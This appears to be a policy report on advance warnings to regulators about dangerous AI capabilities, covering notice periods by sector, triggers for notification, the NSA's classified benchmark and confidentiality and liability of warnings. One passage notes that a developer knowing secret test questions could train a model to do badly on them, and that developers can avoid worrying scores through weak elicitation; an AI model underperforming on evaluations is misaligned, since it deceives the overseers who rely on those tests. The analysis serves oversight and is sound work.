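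Since March 2023, manufacturers seeking approval for new internet-connected medical devices have had to show the FDA how they will find and patch vulnerabilities. Most devices approved earlier are not covered by that requirement, and they are the most likely to have old flaws. The FDA also has little power over hospitals, so it can press a manufacturer to produce a patch but can't require a hospital to install it.

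A hospital can best protect an old device that nobody will patch by separating it from the rest of the network. A well-staffed hospital could do this for its most exposed machines within a few weeks. A rural hospital might need the help that the June executive order directed CISA to give. A warning to the health regulator would be more useful if it triggered that help automatically.

### Biological threats

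Biological capabilities also spread to open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological as well as cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. Making a weapon is much harder than passing such a test because it takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so an attack could come well after open models catch up.

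Countermeasures take even longer to develop. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine against it almost eleven months later. That was exceptionally fast, and it was possible because scientists knew which virus they were targeting and had years of research on related viruses. A notice that a model can help design pathogens would not identify a particular one, so vaccine makers would not know what to target.

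Advance notice would therefore do little for vaccines, but it could still help prevent an attack by allowing time for the measures in O'Brien and colleagues' biological scenario. A health department could contact the main DNA suppliers within days, although designing and testing a better screening method would take months. Most of the benefit depends on the developer agreeing to restrict the model in the meantime. If the developer published the weights when the notice period ended, officials would have to rely on whatever screening was in place by then.

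### Power and water

A power company may have to shut down part of a plant to update the equipment that controls a turbine. Nuclear operators, for example, leave work that needs a shutdown until the reactor stops for refuelling, usually every 18 to 24 months. Some control equipment is also so old that its maker no longer writes patches for it.

The mandatory security standards for the North American grid reflect these constraints. For the more important control systems, a utility must check for new patches at least every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install a relevant patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk another way. On the banking example's assumptions, a utility that used both periods in full would finish 99 days after the warning, nine days after the longest notice period in the table ended. If it wrote a plan instead of installing the patch, the flaw could remain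 for much longer.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve stricter standards, but this normally takes far longer than 90 days. In an emergency, the quickest route would probably be to ask utilities, through an alert, to install a particular patch early.

Water companies have weaker supervision. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction seven months later after several states and water associations challenged it in court. Federal law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, but only every five years. CISA cannot order water companies to do more. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the June order told the agency to issue binding directives for civilian federal systems,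 not local utilities.

At short notice, utilities could close remote connections that suppliers use for maintenance, check that office networks cannot reach control equipment, and make sure enough staff know how to run pumps and valves by hand. When the updated Mythos Preview completed AISI's industrial simulation in May, warning utilities to take these steps would have been more practical than ordering them to patch everything.

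### Where notice comes too late

The table gives rough estimates of what an adequately staffed organisation could finish within each notice period, based on the times above. It assumes attackers get the capability on release day. If they have to wait another four months, much of the work in the 90-day column could be finished even with 14 days' notice.

| | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
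| Banks | Limit access, check backups | Patch a few urgent flaws with little testing | Test patches and install them in stages | Replace unsupported core systems |
| Hospitals | Disconnect devices that don't need the network | Separate the most exposed old devices | Install fixes from device makers | Replace devices nobody can patch |
| Power and water | Close remote connections, prepare to run by hand | Patch office systems | Patch some control equipment | Make repairs that need a shutdown |
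| Biological defence | Alert DNA suppliers | Ask suppliers to check risky orders by hand | Improve some automated screening | Develop vaccines |

Advance notice is most useful for cyber capabilities that threaten widely used software, particularly in banking, where supervisors can make firms act and suppliers can usually write a patch within weeks. Hospitals and utilities can also use it to set up temporary protections, but they won't have time to replace old equipment. For biological capabilities, notice helps only if officials can restrict access to the model or to the materials an attacker would need.

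The differences between the columns suggest that the notice period should depend on the type of release. Thirty days may be enough before a restricted release, because the partners can keep working on repairs after it starts. Ninety days is closer to the minimum before a developer publishes the weights of a model with serious cyber capabilities.

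## Which capabilities count as relevant to a sector

A developer can give a banking supervisor 90 days' notice only if it realises that its model concerns banks. It usually has to judge this from laboratory tests, before it knows what customers will do with the model. Regulators hear nothing if the law defines relevance too narrowly, but too broad a definition brings them so many notices that they may stop reading them.

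### Why relevance is hard to define

The ability to find software flaws, which worried officials most in 2026, affects every sector that runs software. A notice with only that information doesn't help a water regulator decide what to do.

Some of a model's effects depend on what people add to it after release. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", because attackers combine a model with other software and tools and let it act unsupervised. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and may benefit from emphasizing this risk, but a developer could hardly test its model with every tool that users might add later.

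A model can also transform a sector without anyone misusing it. One that diagnoses illness better than doctors may change hospitals more than any hacking tool would. But nearly every capable model will have a large effect on some sector, so a duty to report all such effects would cover almost every release. A workable duty needs a narrower test, such as whether the capability could seriously harm the sector's firms or the people they serve.

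### Four kinds of trigger

**Computing thresholds** are the easiest to apply, because a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how much computing power it will use. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts them as a screen but not as a definition of risk. A developer can keep its training below the threshold, and better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computing. A small amount of further training can also give an existing model new abilities. A computing threshold catches most large general-purpose models, including many harmless ones, but misses small specialised ones. It also doesn't show which regulator the developer should warn.

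**Scores on capability tests** are a more direct guide to risk than computing power. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that the Forum's members mostly use capability thresholds for cyber risk, both for this reason and because capabilities are easier to measure than risk itself. The companies typically ask whether a model would significantly help an unskilled person carry out a sophisticated attack, or could complete a whole attack by itself.

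Companies' thresholds may miss capabilities that matter to a particular sector. One of Meta's thresholds is the automated takeover of a corporate network protected to best-practice standards. Few hospitals are that well protected, so a model might be able to take over a hospital's network long before it reached Meta's threshold. The Forum also notes that the companies' thresholds generally don't cover use by highly skilled, well-funded groups. An electricity regulator worried about hostile states would want to know how such groups might use a model.

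Fixed score thresholds also go out of date. No model solved any of the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview solved most of them. If solving a single challenge triggered a notice, a notice that would have been alarming in 2025 would be routine by the end of 2026.

**Lists of named capabilities** show developers what to look for, and a legislature can assign each item to a regulator. "Designs viruses that DNA suppliers' screening would miss" could go to the health department. But a list covers only the capabilities its drafters thought of. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve developers. Nearly all covered cyberattacks and biological weapons, and half covered AI that speeds up AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation as a separate risk, and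 none listed destabilising financial markets. Some of these policies have since changed, but a law that copied the versions METR compared would have given a market regulator few warnings except about hacking.

**The developer's own judgement** can cover dangers that nobody has listed. The law would require a company to report any serious effect it could reasonably foresee on a sector. Companies already exercise this judgement under their own policies, and the Forum concedes that words like "significant" make their decisions hard to compare. Two developers with equally capable models could reach different answers in good faith. A less careful company could plausibly say that it had foreseen nothing, while a cautious one would report too much because almost anything looks foreseeable after an attack.

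The Forum suggests using a computing threshold to decide which models need a closer look, then comparing each one with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed. This would spare regulators repeated notices about similar models. The reference should be the last model the regulator was notified about. If developers compared each version only with the one before, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous model without triggering a notice.

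### The NSA's classified benchmark

The US government uses a secret capability test to decide what counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the June executive order, the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon. The Treasury helps build the test, but the order doesn't list it, or any health or energy agency, among those the director consults on the decision.

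Under the order, officials will share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn its own result. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." But the NSA would normally need the developer's help to test an unreleased model, so if a company stayed out of the programme, the label might come only after its model was on sale, too late for an early warning.

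Little else about the test is public. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not say whether any developer had yet provided an unreleased model. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the range of models covered as unknown.

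It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them, and they might reveal the NSA's own hacking methods. The threshold could still be public. De Mooy points out that export controls have long set public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their methods of assessment classified. With a public threshold, a developer could predict whether its model was covered, and a bank supervisor would know what the label meant.

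The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. Independent assessment would make the cyber results more trustworthy but would not widen the test beyond cyber.

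The narrowness of a cyber benchmark is the main problem for health and financial regulators. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as the Center for American Progress summarises it, divides the risks of frontier AI into misuse, malfunctions and the systemic effects of widespread use. A cyber benchmark measures one kind of misuse. It would not detect a model's ability to design pathogens, its tendency to recommend the wrong dose of a drug, or the effect on share prices of thousands of customers following its advice. A health regulator would be seriously mistaken to take the absence of a label as reassurance.

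CAISI has a broader remit. According to its parent agency, NIST (2026), developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from across government may join the tests. Sector regulators that don't take part need published results, which may be harder to get. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised reports in June that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. CAISI still published its evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so any such order did not end all publication.

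### Five hard cases

#### Microsoft's diagnostic system

MAI-DxO imitates a panel of doctors by coordinating several language models that ask questions, order virtual tests and refine their reasoning before making a diagnosis (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare*). King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The comparison was rather unfair because the physicians had to work without colleagues or reference materials. In Microsoft's October 2026 study, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, physicians could use reference materials, and the system still got 83% of very hard cases right, against 36% for the physicians, and 80% of more typical emergency cases, against 47%.

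A computing threshold would miss the system because Microsoft can build it from existing models without a new large training run, and a cyber test would miss it too. A list of relevant capabilities could include medical diagnosis, but it is unclear what a health regulator would do with the notice. American law already treats much diagnostic software as a medical device, and the FDA can demand evidence before a company sells it, although some tools that only advise doctors are exempt. A notice would be more useful for a general chatbot that patients start to rely on for diagnosis, since its developer may never have presented it as a medical product. The distinction between general chatbots and medical products could quickly become unclear. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* says the company expects a frontier healthcare model it is creating with the Mayo Clinic to improve its Copilot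 Health service.

#### Google DeepMind's findings on RSA

In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*. RSA is encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. One weakness bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk. US government standards stopped allowing keys this short for new signatures after 2013, but some old equipment may still depend on them.

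DeepMind announced discoveries and did not release a model, so a trigger tied to release would miss them. Ordinary vulnerability disclosure doesn't fit well either, because the weakness is in a method that many products share and no single company can patch it. A duty triggered by what a model has demonstrably done would work better, if it accounted for severity. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) describes a similar discovery in July, when Claude models found weaknesses in reduced versions of AES, a widely used encryption standard, and in candidates for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. No system in use was compromised. If the capability were listed only as "finds weaknesses in encryption", a bank supervisor would receive notices about both discoveries, but only DeepMind's would give banks a reason to look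 for old equipment.

#### A biological design tool

Some biological models that produce protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text need relatively little computing power. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, released in 2024, used about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered ESM3 but also many tools that pose no danger.

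Tests for these tools are less developed than tests for chatbots. METR quotes the technology company G42 as saying there is less research on evaluating and reducing the tools' risks. For now, a named capability is probably the best trigger for the duty to warn, as long as the law covers university laboratories and small companies as well as large developers.

#### Voice imitation for fraud

A criminal who can imitate a customer's voice may be able to get past a bank's telephone security. In 2024 OpenAI said that its Voice Engine model could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. The company held back a general release and publicly recommended that banks phase out voice-based authentication. This was effectively an early warning to a sector, and it came entirely from the developer's judgement. Voice imitation made the model relevant to banks, regardless of its cyber skills or computing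 power.

A list could name the capability, but the wording would affect whether developers could test for it before release. The closest item in the Frontier Model Forum's comparison is Meta's threshold for widespread economic damage through "scaled long form fraud and scams", but it describes the damage, most of which would appear only after release. Developers could test beforehand for an entry such as "imitates a specific person's voice well enough to pass a bank's checks".

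#### Trading agents that act alike

Suppose 50 investment firms build trading agents on the same model. Each agent behaves sensibly by itself, but bad news makes them all sell the same shares within seconds. Prices fall, which makes them sell more. Something like this happened in August 2007, when hedge funds with similar computer-driven strategies lost heavily within days as some of them sold their holdings.

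Testing a single agent would not show this. De Mooy argues that current rules apply to individual models, while risk increasingly comes from systems of interacting models. The developer can't reasonably foresee the crash either, because it doesn't know its customers' strategies or how much money they manage. The trading firms know more, and market regulators already supervise them, so regulators would probably learn more by asking these firms which models their agents use than by waiting for a notice from the developer.

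| Case | Computing threshold | Test score | Named list | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic system | Misses | Needs a medical test | Catches if it includes diagnosis | Catches |
| RSA findings | Misses | Catches if it tests code-breaking | Catches if it covers discoveries | Catches |
| Biological design tool | Misses, unless set separately | Needs better biological tests | Catches | Uncertain |
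| Voice imitation | Usually misses | Needs a voice test | Catches if worded well | Probably catches |
| Similar trading agents | May flag the model but not the danger | Misses, unless many agents take part | Hard to word | Probably misses |

The developer's judgement does well in the table partly because the companies announced these results themselves. It would do much worse if a company wanted to hide a result.

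### What a loose trigger costs

As an invented example, suppose six developers each make four releases a year, and each release could affect any of six sectors. That makes 144 pairs of release and sector. In five of them, the release has a capability that seriously endangers the sector. The trigger catches 90% of the serious pairs but wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

| Per year, on average | Serious | Not serious | Total |
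|---|---|---|---|
| Notice sent | 4.5 | 27.8 | 32.3 |
| No notice | 0.5 | 111.2 | 111.7 |
| All combinations | 5 | 139 | 144 |

Only about one in seven notices (4.5 of about 32) concerns a real danger. The trigger is fairly accurate, but serious cases are so rare that false alarms outnumber them even when the false alarm rate is modest.

Each regulator would receive five or six of the thirty-two notices a year, few enough to handle. But a notice that mattered would arrive only about once every 16 months, and by then the staff might have learned to ignore them. If officials took 15 days to assess each notice, as in the earlier banking example, they would spend about 70 days a year on false alarms.

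In the example, the five serious cases are spread evenly, but a single model that can break into a common operating system could account for all of them. A regulator might then go years without an important warning before receiving one in the same week as every other sector's regulator.

A stricter trigger would produce fewer false alarms but miss more serious cases. If it wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless combinations but caught 60% of serious ones, three in ten notices would concern a serious case. Two serious cases a year would go unreported, compared with one every two years under the looser trigger. For banks and power companies, reading 20 or so extra notices is probably worth it to miss fewer serious cases.

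The real error rates would depend heavily on the penalties. American banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, and they have much more to fear from missing one than from reporting too many. Banks and other businesses with the same duty, such as casinos and money transfer firms, filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. Banks call some of their reports "defensive filing". An AI developer that faced a large fine for silence and no penalty for an unnecessary notice would behave much the same way.

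Other incentives lead to under-reporting. A developer that fears government interference may interpret a borderline result in its own favour. If the duty depends on a test score, a developer can also avoid a worrying score by not running the test, or by giving the model too little time and poor tools. Specifying the tests and requiring developers to file every result would help, because developers would no longer have to judge whether a result warrants a report. Reports made in good faith should carry no penalty, even if they turn out to be wrong.

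### Making notices more useful

#### Tiers of urgency

Regulators could keep the trigger for notices broad and sort the notices by urgency. A notice would be urgent if the developer had shown that its model could attack systems the sector uses, and if hostile users might get the capability soon. Developers could send the rest in a quarterly batch. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so they always have another tier to watch for.

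Suppose a second test, specific to each sector, sorts the 32 notices in the invented example. It marks 90% of the serious ones as urgent, correctly moves 80% of the others to the quarterly batch, and makes its mistakes independently of the first test. About ten notices would remain urgent, and four of those would be serious. Roughly once every two years the test would put a serious notice in the batch, but the regulator would still have it and could notice the error.

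The tiers work only if someone other than the developer can change the rating. Otherwise, a developer could mark everything urgent to limit its liability, or routine to avoid delaying its launch.

#### Lists that regulators update

De Mooy wants any trigger to come with the authority to update its criteria. Sector regulators are well placed to propose changes. A bank supervisor, for example, is likely to hear about voice fraud before an AI developer does. But official lists tend to change slowly. American law requires health officials to review their list of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins every two years. The length of cyber task that a model can complete would grow about 34-fold in two years at the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February.

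American drug law offers a precedent for a faster process. The government can place a new drug under temporary control 30 days after giving notice, and then has two years to decide whether to make the control permanent. A financial regulator could similarly add a capability to its list for, say, six months while it consulted on a permanent rule. Items should also expire unless the regulator renews them, so that developers don't have to keep reporting abilities that every free model has.

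#### Joint tests with each sector

Designing tests with the sector would do most to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. For example, Mythos Preview's failure in April on the AI Security Institute's "Cooling Tower" simulation revealed little about the danger to industrial equipment, because the model never properly attempted the part involving that equipment. An electricity engineer might have asked for a second version that started inside the control network.

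Since 2014 the Bank of England has run a scheme called CBEST, in which hired testers imitate real attackers and try to break into banks. The Bank's staff could help build a realistic copy of a payment system for AI developers to use in tests. Hospital technicians could do the same for a network full of old scanners and infusion pumps. In the United States, CAISI would be well placed to run the tests through its existing arrangement for bringing in evaluators from other agencies, if it invited the Federal Reserve, the FDA and the energy regulators to join.

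Good tests would be expensive to build and would need frequent updates. Their designers would also have to keep the details secret, because an accurate copy of a payment system would be useful to a thief. Banks could probably afford their own tests, but a government laboratory would have to build one for all the small water companies, because they could not afford their own.

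## Keeping warnings confidential

A warning that an unreleased model can break into payment software would interest thieves, share traders, rival developers and foreign spies. The developer therefore wants to write down as little as possible, but a banking supervisor can't act if told only that something is wrong. Recipients don't all need the same information, so most copies can omit much of the sensitive detail.

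### What a warning can leave out

| Sensitive content | In the banking example | Who must know it | What others can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | How the company built the model and when it plans to launch it | Recipients need only the earliest possible release date | Training methods, data, design and prices |
| Details that help attackers | The flaws the model used and how it used them | The software's maker and whoever verifies the result | The working attack |
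| Information that moves share prices | The name of the company whose software failed | The supervisor and, before long, the banks that use it | The AI developer's name, in copies for banks |
| National security information | Classified test results, or intelligence about who is seeking the capability | Officials with security clearance | Everything except the advice that follows from it |

Trade secrets are the easiest to protect, because a supervisor has no use for a model's training methods. O'Brien and colleagues already leave them off their reporting form.

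The name of the affected software is harder to handle. A supervisor needs it to ask which banks are exposed, but if it leaks, attackers will know where to look, and those with a capable model may not need to know much else. The developer should therefore give the software's maker the full technical account first. The supervisor could receive the name and severity at the same time, and the banks could be told once a patch or temporary protection is ready.

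Editing a warning doesn't help much with share prices, since news that a supplier's product is unsafe is enough to move them. It is safer to keep a list of who has received the warning and forbid those people to trade. US law already bars federal officials from trading on confidential information they get through their work.

Some AI test results are national security information. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that examinations of brokers by FINRA, the American securities industry's own regulator, have never produced such information. The Council expects a body with early access to every leading developer's models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Hersman's "tear lines" would keep such results out of a banking supervisor's copy of a warning.

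A useful notice could then fit on one page. It might say that the model took control of a test copy of a named payment program in six of ten attempts, that nobody outside the company will have the model before 1 March, and that the program's maker has had the details since 10 January.

### Who heard first about Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017, Google's security researchers told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm about design flaws in most modern processors. The flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, let one program read data in other programs' memory, including passwords. The companies kept the flaws secret while they and some large customers prepared fixes, and planned to announce them on 9 January 2018.

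The companies kept the flaws secret for seven months, but the news came out a week earlier than planned. The programmers who maintain Linux work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through an unusually large change. The technology site The Register published part of the explanation on 2 January, and the companies confirmed the flaws the next day. Software repairs can reveal a secret even if nobody leaks a document, which is a particular problem when a warning leads hundreds of banks to patch the same program.

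The Wall Street Journal then reported that Intel had told several customers about the flaws, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Intel told Congress that it had not contacted US-CERT, the government's cyber response team, before the news broke because it knew of no attacks using the flaws. At a Senate hearing in July, lawmakers worried that the Chinese government had probably learned of the flaws before the US government did. There is no public evidence that China used the information.

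Intel had a practical reason to tell Lenovo, one of the largest computer makers, which had to prepare repairs for its own machines. It had no comparable reason to leave out US-CERT. Smaller cloud companies such as Joyent were also not told, and weeks later Joyent was still catching up with rivals that had known for months. Despite the long preparation, some of Intel's updates made computers restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January it told customers to stop installing them. A wider group of testers might have caught the problem, but would also have made an early leak more likely.

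The episode also showed that holding market-moving information can expose executives to suspicion. In November 2017, five months after Intel learned of the flaws, its chief executive sold shares worth about $39 million. Intel said the sale was unrelated and followed a prearranged plan, but that plan was made only in October. Keeping a register of who knows what, and banning those people from trading, would deter insider trading and protect honest executives from suspicion.

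A legal duty to warn named recipients would have settled in advance whether to tell US-CERT. It would have helped less in deciding which private companies to tell, because no statute could list every firm that might need to fix a processor flaw.

### Governments that exploit what they receive

Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The rules also forbid people to pass unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Within months of the rules taking effect, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the government about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. One of the company's engineers had found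 the flaw and reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j.

Critics fear that China's intelligence services use these reports to attack other countries before patches exist. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, found that the ministry shared its database with other bodies, including one connected to the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft had noticed Chinese hacking groups using more unknown flaws in the rules' first full year and thought the increase was probably linked to the rules. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because well-funded hackers can also find flaws themselves or buy them.

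The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower. From 11 September 2026, it requires manufacturers to report only severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, and more detail within 72. While the law was still in draft, dozens of security experts signed an open letter warning that many governments would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which they could use for spying or which could be stolen. The experts wanted an explicit ban on using the list for spying. Under the final text, the national team that receives a report can delay passing it to other countries if it has security grounds for doing so. It is also somewhat reassuring that each flaw on the list is already known to at least one attacker, whereas a Chinese report may concern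 a flaw that nobody has used.

Democracies also keep software flaws secret for their own use. The NSA kept one in Microsoft Windows for years, until its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked in 2017. The WannaCry ransomware attack then used the same flaw and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

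A warning about a model's capability would be less useful to a spy agency than a list of security flaws. But under the voluntary US framework, officials get the model itself, and one of the agencies involved, the NSA, both hacks foreign networks and defends American ones. A developer might well trust the Federal Reserve more, since it has no hacking operations that could use the model. This favours notifying regulators directly rather than through a central office, at least if security agencies run that office. A ban on offensive use would help under either arrangement, although outsiders could rarely tell whether an intelligence agency had obeyed it.

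### Legal protection for the sender

A confidential warning can become public through a records request, a lawsuit or a leak. American law is most helpful against the first.

Anyone can ask a federal agency for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Its exemptions cover commercial information that a company keeps private, bank examination reports, and classified material. A developer's test results would probably qualify as commercial information, but the agency would have to decide request by request, and anyone whose request was denied could sue.

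A statute can remove the doubt by explicitly exempting the warnings. New York's RAISE Act does this for incident reports, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* adds that the exemption also covers developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Such an exemption lets officials refuse a public request, but it doesn't necessarily stop a court from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit.

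In court, the bank examination privilege allows banking agencies to withhold their confidential exchanges with the banks they supervise, so that both can speak frankly. But a judge can override the privilege for good cause, and it generally protects an agency's opinions better than plain facts. It also may not cover a report from an AI developer, which is not a bank. Supervisory confidentiality can hinder repairs too, because a bank usually needs a suitable contract or the agency's permission before it shows supervisory material to an outside supplier.

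The broadest protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is due to expire on 11 December 2026. The Act, which security specialists call "CISA 2015" but which is separate from the agency CISA, encourages companies to share information about cyber threats with the government and one another. According to Mayer Brown (2025), information shared with the federal government under the Act is exempt from federal and state public-records laws. According to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), companies also keep legal privilege over what they share, and the Act limits both their liability and the government's use of the information for regulatory enforcement.

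Congress has repeatedly renewed the Act for short periods. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* records that it lapsed on 30 September 2025 and that lawmakers revived it on 12 November in the bill that ended a government shutdown. That extension ran out on 30 January 2026. Inside Privacy dates the next renewal to 3 February. That renewal lasted until the end of September, and a stopgap now runs to 11 December. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the House's annual defence bill contained a ten-year extension but the Senate's did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. Trump's cyber officials want a simple extension.

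If the Act lapsed, companies would still be protected from liability for actions they took while it was in force (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). But a developer that planned to share its findings on 12 December would have a good reason to share them earlier or not at all.

Even if Congress renews it, the Act is poorly suited to warnings about AI models. It protects voluntary sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". A specific flaw or method of attack is an indicator, but a statement that a model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts may not be, and a warning about pathogens certainly isn't. Compulsory reports would also need separate protection, because the Act was written for companies that choose to share.

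The limit on regulatory use could also discourage supervisors from acting on warnings. Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as a prohibition on using shared information for federal, state and local regulation and enforcement. This reassures developers that what they disclose won't be used against them, but a banking supervisor might hesitate to order a bank to install a patch based on a warning received under the Act. The Act allows such information to inform rules about preventing cyber threats, but it is less clear whether it allows an order to a single bank. A duty to warn should protect the developer that reports while leaving the supervisor free to use the warning to regulate other firms.

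### Liability for the recipient

A private warning gives a company knowledge that a court may later hold against it. This is Shah's main concern about the April bank meeting.

Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors must make a good-faith effort to run a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention, and must respond to the warning signs it produces. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a lawsuit proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board seemed to have no system for monitoring food safety. Shah points out in the Yale Journal on Regulation that no court has decided whether a personal warning from the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve counts as such a warning sign. A judge would very likely decide that it does. Shareholders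 would still have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, which is difficult. In 2022, a Delaware court dismissed a similar claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach thousands of customers.

The second risk is securities disclosure. A 2023 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to describe how they manage material cyber risks and how their boards oversee them. A bank's lawyers can't judge whether its filings are still accurate if only the chief executive knows what the officials said. The rule also requires companies to report a material incident within four business days of finding it material, but a warning would not trigger this requirement because no incident has occurred yet. The bank could describe the general risk to investors without revealing the model or the software.

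Shah's third risk comes from consumer protection law, under which the Federal Trade Commission could judge a firm's security by what it had learned from the warning. A federal appeals court allowed this approach in a case against the hotel group Wyndham. The risk is smaller for the companies most likely to receive a warning. The FTC has no authority over banks, whose own regulators enforce the equivalent ban on unfair practices, and its powers mostly don't reach non-profit hospitals. But Shah also notes that private plaintiffs could use the same standard.

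The confidential written summary that Shah proposes would show what a company was told and when. That record would protect a bank that responded sensibly but expose one that did nothing. The bank examination privilege may not cover a copy sent to a hospital chain, and Congress would have to create an equivalent privilege for other sectors.

A bank can face some liability without receiving a private warning. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a top New York regulator has told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful model can require them to update their risk assessments. A bank that ignored the public announcement of Mythos Preview could therefore already face liability. A confidential notice would have informed it a few weeks earlier. That adds to the bank's exposure, so in return it needs instructions it can follow, such as which software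 to check and by when.

### Sharing New York's reports through a financial platform

New York will soon hold reports that other states cannot otherwise see. The RAISE Act text published by the New York State Senate lets the state's new AI office share incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use, with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. In September, Narayan proposed sharing them with other states over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would not require new legislation.

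The Conference of State Bank Supervisors already has a system of this type, the State Examination System, which lets state agencies share information and examine companies together. It is part of the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, which states use to license mortgage lenders and other financial firms. The AI office's colleagues in New York's Department of Financial Services know this field well. Using an established system would also avoid months of building and testing a new one.

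The proposal works best for banking. The conference's list of agencies that use the system includes Alabama's banking department, Arizona's insurance and financial regulator, and California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation. If a model threatened small banks that shared a payment processor, these are the regulators who should be warned. A hospital inspector or an electricity commission would not see the report unless a financial regulator forwarded it, which that regulator might not be allowed to do.

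The confidentiality of the copies is less certain. The RAISE Act exempts any report that the office sends to another government body from disclosure under New York's public-records law. That exemption doesn't bind other states, so a state that receives a copy could have to disclose it under its own law. A 2008 federal mortgage law partly solves this for the licensing system by preserving the confidentiality of information shared there among officials who oversee mortgages or financial services. That protection may well not extend to a report about an AI model, so New York should ask before uploading one. For health and energy regulators, the states would need separate agreements or a federal statute.

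Before sharing a report, New York's office may consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The list omits information that could move share prices, which is odd because the office is part of a financial regulator. However, bank examiners are already subject to strict trading rules, and the office could require other recipients to follow the same rules.

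Timing limits the proposal more than secrecy does. Only the summaries of internal use could give other states an early warning, and only if the office sent them promptly. The law does not require the office to send them at all.

### Secrecy and public scrutiny

Confidentiality also protects developers that play down worrying results and officials who leave warnings unread. Because the briefings on Mythos Preview are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether US officials spent the weeks before the bank meeting checking Anthropic's claims, planning a response or doing nothing.

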